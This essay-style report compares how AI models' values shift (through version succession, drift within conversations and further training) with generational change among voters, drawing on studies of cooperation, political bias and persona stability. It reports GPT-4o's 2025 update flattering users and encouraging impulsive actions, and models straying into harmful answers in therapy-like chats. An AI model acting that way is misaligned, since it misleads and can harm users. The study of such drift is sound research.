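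To find out whether today's young voters differ permanently from older ones, researchers will have to follow the same birth years into their thirties and beyond, and through presidencies of both parties. They should also compare these voters with older ones in each election. In the model, people who were 18 in 2026 will leave their most impressionable years in 2032, and their generation's preference won't be nearly fixed until they reach 40 in 2048.

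## Whether AI systems drift by succession or during use

An AI system's values might also change without any break between the system and its makers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text and from ratings of their answers. If either changes, the answers may change too, even if the developer's aims stay the same. "Values" here means only regular patterns in a model's behavior, such as how often its answers support a policy or flatter a user.

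No study seems to have directly tested the analogy between successive AI models and human generations. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) comes closest. It groups models by release year, much as demographers group people by birth year, but it examines how long models stay in scientific use, not their values.

A model's values could change by three routes. The table gives the closest human counterpart of each and a way to test for it.

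| Route | What changes | Human counterpart | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | A newer model replaces an older one | Cohort replacement | Put the same questions to successive versions |
| Drift in use | The conversation so far, or notes stored from earlier ones | Temporary change in an adult | Question one version before and after a conversation, then in a fresh one |
| Further training | The weights of an existing model | Lasting change in an adult | Question the model before and after the training |

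A model's weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts in training and that determine how the model responds. They normally stay fixed while people use the model, so drift during a conversation ends when the conversation does, unless the service has stored something from it.

### Comparing successive versions

Suppose one version of a chatbot supports a policy in 40 percent of its answers and its successor does so in 60 percent. If 90 percent of conversations move to the successor, the average rises from 40 to 58 percent, although neither version has changed.

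Real differences between versions can be much larger. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent.

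Part of the fall in OpenAI's cooperation rate comes from comparing models of different sizes, because Nano models are smaller than Minis. But the rate for Minis alone fell from 50.3 to 38.5 and then to 6.3 percent. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, so the decline may be confined to small models.

Both companies' models presumably learn from much of the same internet, so we would expect newer text to move them in the same direction. Their opposite trends suggest that the companies' training methods matter more, which is also Affonso's explanation. However, cooperation in a game is only a loose measure of values.

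Political answers have changed less. *Changing Tunes* put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers moved slightly to the right, and the shifts often coincided with new releases, as we would expect if drift happens when new models replace old ones.

An average can also hide a change in how a model treats different people. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with chatbots from six developers, in which otherwise identical users revealed randomly assigned political identities. He also compared two versions of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Grok 3 adjusted its answers on abortion towards both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Grok's average position stayed flat, so a single score for political bias would not have shown the change.

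Successive versions of a model don't always change in the same direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how evenly models handle requests from opposite political sides. GPT-5 scored 64.7 percent, GPT-5.1 52.1, GPT-5.2 43.0 and GPT-5.5 57.2. A study comparing only two of these versions could have reported a decline or a recovery, depending on the pair.

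*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) found a more regular pattern, with newer models scoring lower than their predecessors on 26 of 30 comparisons of undesirable traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But the comparisons come from only four pairs of models, so they are much weaker evidence than 30 independent results. One pair also compares a Claude Sonnet model with one from Claude Haiku, a line of smaller models.

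### Drift within a conversation

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift inside three openly available models. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters, such as a ghost or a bard. They had other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant character in conversations on coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The models gave harmful answers more often when they were further from the assistant character.

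This drift looks more like a settled disposition with temporary influences than like active updating. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next response fell along that direction, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. If each message had moved the model on from its previous position, we would expect the messages to predict the movement better than the position. In one conversation, instructions to play a dealer in inside information took a model far from its usual character, and ordinary requests for explanations brought it back. A user can still keep a model away from its baseline through sustained pressure, because each message builds on the conversation before it.

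Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after various tasks. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its answers and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 percent. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts. Web research had less effect, changing between 1.7 and 10.8 percent of answers across six models.

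The debate figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose safety questions that one model answered and another refused. Random variation probably explains little of the change in GPT-5, because GPT-5's own figure after web research was only 1.7 percent. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the results may not hold for their successors.

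*PoliticsBench* (2026) found much more stability. It put eight models through a four-stage role-play, and no model's political score moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. The two findings are compatible because the role-play was not designed to change the models' positions, and because Geng and colleagues counted changed answers in both directions, which can cancel out in an average. Drift during use would shift a chatbot's overall values only if many separate conversations pushed it in the same direction.

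Stored memory could make drift last longer. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed four weeks of repeated conversations with GPT-4.1. The chance that the model would respond to expressed distress by setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere rose by about 3.7 percentage points a week. The mix of users' emotional states did not detectably change over that time, so it is unlikely to explain the rise. Possible causes include memory and an unannounced change to the service. A researcher could tell these apart by asking the same questions with memory switched off.

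### The GPT-4o update and training on use

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the model moved away from its makers' intentions, which had not changed.

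OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the new reward weakened the main one, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said that other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, may have contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter statement from OpenAI, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

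OpenAI's checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar user preferences. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and it did well on the standard tests, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

It is harder to say whether one model changed or another replaced it. Each major update involves new post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. OpenAI describes that stage as starting from the raw model, so the April version may have been trained anew from that model rather than from the earlier GPT-4o. Either way, users would have seen the same name and a changed personality.

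Laboratory experiments can follow the same weights through training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four small open models and tested them during training with 550 questions on 11 topics. They first trained each model to imitate example answers. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, raised one model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Nearly all of the rise came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic examples, made the same model 15 percentage points more likely to support immigration.

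Users wrote the questions in WildChat, but GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. So training on data from use can pass on an older model's values as well as its users' values.

They then trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and concluded that this standard step changes values little or not at all. That conclusion is too strong for some topics. On climate change, the three training methods they tried raised the probability of a supportive answer by 1, 20 and 27 points, and the two larger increases exceed the 15 points from Alpaca. In standard datasets, the two answers in a pair differ mostly in style. When the researchers used synthetic pairs whose answers took opposite positions, one method moved the models' values much further, another moved them modestly and the third left them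 almost unchanged.

These experiments began with raw models that had never served users. They make it plausible that further training could change a deployed assistant's values, but the GPT-4o case is more direct evidence that user ratings can change them.

### Panels with a hidden change of respondent

A version of an AI model with fixed weights does not change with age. If a researcher keeps its instructions and settings the same, turns off web search and memory, and starts a new conversation each time, the chance of each answer should stay constant. This largely removes the problem of separating age, period and cohort effects, because a researcher can put the same questions to an old version and its successor on the same day, but cannot interview a 65-year-old as she was at 25. The comparison is possible only while the old version is available, and developers often retire models without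 publishing their weights.

Ordinary users can't hold a chatbot fixed in this way. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five chatbot configurations through their consumer websites, twice a day for 30 days. Each configuration scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5, and also scored those of 15 hypothetical reforms. Two scores for the same action on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, which gives a measure of random variation. For four of the five configurations, scores 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores one day apart.

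Mistral's chatbot was the exception. Halfway through the month, the company moved the account to a new version of its service, and the chatbot's average confidence in its scores for the presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. The most visible sign of the move was a renamed option. A researcher who treated the month's answers as panel data from one model would have concluded that the model had become much less confident, when the service had probably replaced it with a different one.

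Vasilyev found two other changes that were even harder to notice. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different training cutoff date, wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less beneficial. He suspects that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. Claude Opus 5 was much more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out, and he could not establish why.

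A product name is a poor substitute for a birth cohort because the model behind it can change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of users who objected to the retirement of GPT-4o, similarly distinguishes a model's name from the service people receive. Researchers need a fixed version identifier, and should repeat some questions often enough to notice if the model behind that identifier changes.

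### Where the analogy fails

Developers choose much of a model's equivalent of culture, including the example answers and reward signals, while parents and teachers have far less control over what shapes a generation. A difference between versions may therefore be deliberate. The change in Grok could be a decision by xAI or an accident of training, and Timoneda notes that outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a behaviour. GPT-4o is a clearer case of unintended drift because the update broke a rule OpenAI had already published.

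Copies of a model also share one set of weights. In a human cohort, some people leave a church while others stay, but an update to a model changes every copy at once. The update would look like a period effect on a graph of the chatbot's answers. A million conversations with one version can provide a precise measurement of that version, but they don't increase the number of versions being compared.

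New models can also learn from older ones. OpenAI says that some of the example answers it uses in training come from existing models. Mannheim thought that new people change a culture because they come to it fresh, but a model trained to imitate its predecessor's answers may inherit the predecessor's habits much more closely than people do. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests that language models could preserve present-day norms by shaping the text that later models learn from. But in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), where each model in a chain learned from the output of earlier ones, the models' political posts became more neutral.

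The speed test can't distinguish succession from change during use either, because replacing a model can be as fast as any change within one. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and once returned users to an earlier version in around 24 hours. Unlike the replacement of a human generation, replacing a model is also easy to undo if the developer has kept the old weights.
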